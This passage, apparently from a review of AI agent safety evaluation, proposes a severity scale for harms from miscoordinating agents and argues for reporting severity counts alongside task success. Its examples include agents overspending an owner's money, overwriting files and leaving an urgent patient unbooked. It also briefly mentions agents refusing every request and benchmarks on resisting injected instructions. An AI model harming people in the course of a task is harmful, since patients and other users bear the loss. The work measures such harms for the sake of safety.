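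A scale also has to account for who bears the loss. The lowest of five levels in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes financial losses below $10,000. A loss of that size may be negligible for a large company, but not for a student whose agent spent their rent money. *AI Harmonics* (2025) deals with this by giving each group of affected people its own severity value.

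Time to detection and likelihood of recurrence come from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. In a common version, they rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. If a missed urgent patient gets 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, the product is 60. A duplicated report rated 2, 8 and 4 gets 64, so it looks like the more pressing problem. Keeping likelihood separate from severity is safer. The method also usually starts from a part that fails, so an analyst studying miscoordination would have to list the interactions between agents instead.

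Jones and colleagues had a language model grade the harm in each run as none, minimal, low, medium, high or critical. When people reviewed a sample of the runs the model had flagged as harmful, they confirmed that 79.5 per cent were, so a person should check at least the serious cases.

The following scheme combines these parts. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether different reviewers would reach the same grades.

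| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| 0: inefficiency | The agents wasted effort, at a cost their owner had agreed to bear |
| 1: minor harm | The agents damaged data or delayed a service, but someone can repair it fully before it causes a lasting loss |
| 2: serious harm | Part of the loss is permanent, or people who don't run the agents lose money, work or a service |
| 3: severe harm | The loss puts someone's health, safety or livelihood at risk, or it permanently affects many outsiders |

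If a result fits more than one row, the highest grade applies. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses the same rule for medical advice, because its severity levels are ranks and adding them would be meaningless. It also counts the kinds of harm present, to distinguish an answer with one kind from an answer with five.

Slow detection can raise the grade. If a company keeps old versions of a file for 30 days and nobody notices an overwrite for 40, the loss is permanent and the grade goes from 1 to 2. The likelihood of recurrence doesn't change the grade, but it helps people decide what to fix first. A minor harm that happens every hour may deserve attention before a serious one that happens once in ten years.

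| | Duplicated report | Overwritten but recoverable file | Urgent patient left unbooked | Exhausted quota that stops other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, apart from the wasted tokens | Yes, from an earlier version | No, a later appointment can't restore the lost time | Partly: the quota renews, but users may miss deadlines |
| How far does it reach? | One task | One file and the people who use it | One patient | Everyone who shares the quota |
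| Who bears the loss? | The agents' owner | The agents' owner | The patient | The other users |
| How soon will someone notice? | On seeing both reports | Perhaps not for weeks | Perhaps only when the patient calls again or gets worse | At once, though the cause may be unclear |
| Will it happen again? | Likely if nobody divides the work | Likely without a version check | Likely if agents don't complete bookings | Likely until someone limits each user |
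| **Grade** | **0** | **1** | **3** | **2** |
| Did an agent intend harm? | No | No | No | No |
| Did an agent break an instruction? | No | No | Depends on the clinic's rules | No |

The last two rows are separate from the grade because they describe the agents rather than the loss. They help divide blame and choose a remedy. If an agent ignored a rule about urgent patients, the developer can work on making agents obey it, but if there was no such rule, somebody has to write one. The patient waits just as long in both cases, so a lack of bad intent shouldn't reduce the grade.

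The grades depend on details that a short description leaves out. An exhausted quota would be grade 3 if another user needed the system to answer emergency calls. A duplicated report would be more than an inefficiency if both copies triggered a payment. Any of Khan's overspending cases would be grade 2 if the bill exceeded what the owner had agreed to spend.

A grade also doesn't establish that miscoordination caused the loss. If the clinic had no appointment to move, the patient would have gone unbooked however well its agents worked together.

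### Reporting severity beside task success

Averaging severity can hide the worst events. Suppose two teams each handle 100 jobs. The first completes 98 and leaves two urgent patients unbooked. The second completes 94 and overwrites six files that someone later restores. If each unbooked patient has a severity of 3 and each overwritten file a severity of 1, both teams average 0.06, since (2 × 3)/100 = (6 × 1)/100. The first team also has the higher success rate, although most people would surely prefer the second.

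The average treats one severe harm as equal to three minor ones, but the numbers only show the order of the grades. Li and colleagues recommend weighting harms by severity, which would at least make the relative weights explicit. If a severe harm counted as 1,000 minor ones, the second team would score much better. Someone would still have to justify that weight, and readers who preferred another would need the separate counts to apply it. It is simpler to report the success rate with the number of events at each grade.

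Averaging over different kinds of harm causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model when users asked for harmful actions, but the safest on one test of resisting instructions hidden in its data. An average of the two results would describe neither well. A team's record on miscoordination could differ just as much from its record on resisting attacks.

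Severity shouldn't replace task success either, because a team that does nothing would cause very little harm itself. Of the 40 benchmarks in the review, 24 report only safety, so they can't distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses every request. Li and colleagues therefore also want a joint measure of safety and usefulness. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark they describe, counts a task as complete only if the agent also followed the safety policies. Agents completed less than two-thirds as many tasks by that count as they did when violations were ignored. Such a measure is a useful summary, but it treats every violation alike, so the counts by severity grade should still be reported with it.

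Evaluators also have to report the number of runs with the results, since a short test can miss rare harm. The worst recorded grade can only stay the same or rise as testing continues, so comparing teams by it puts the most thoroughly tested team at a disadvantage. A team with one severe harm in 1,000 runs may well be safer than a team with none in 50.
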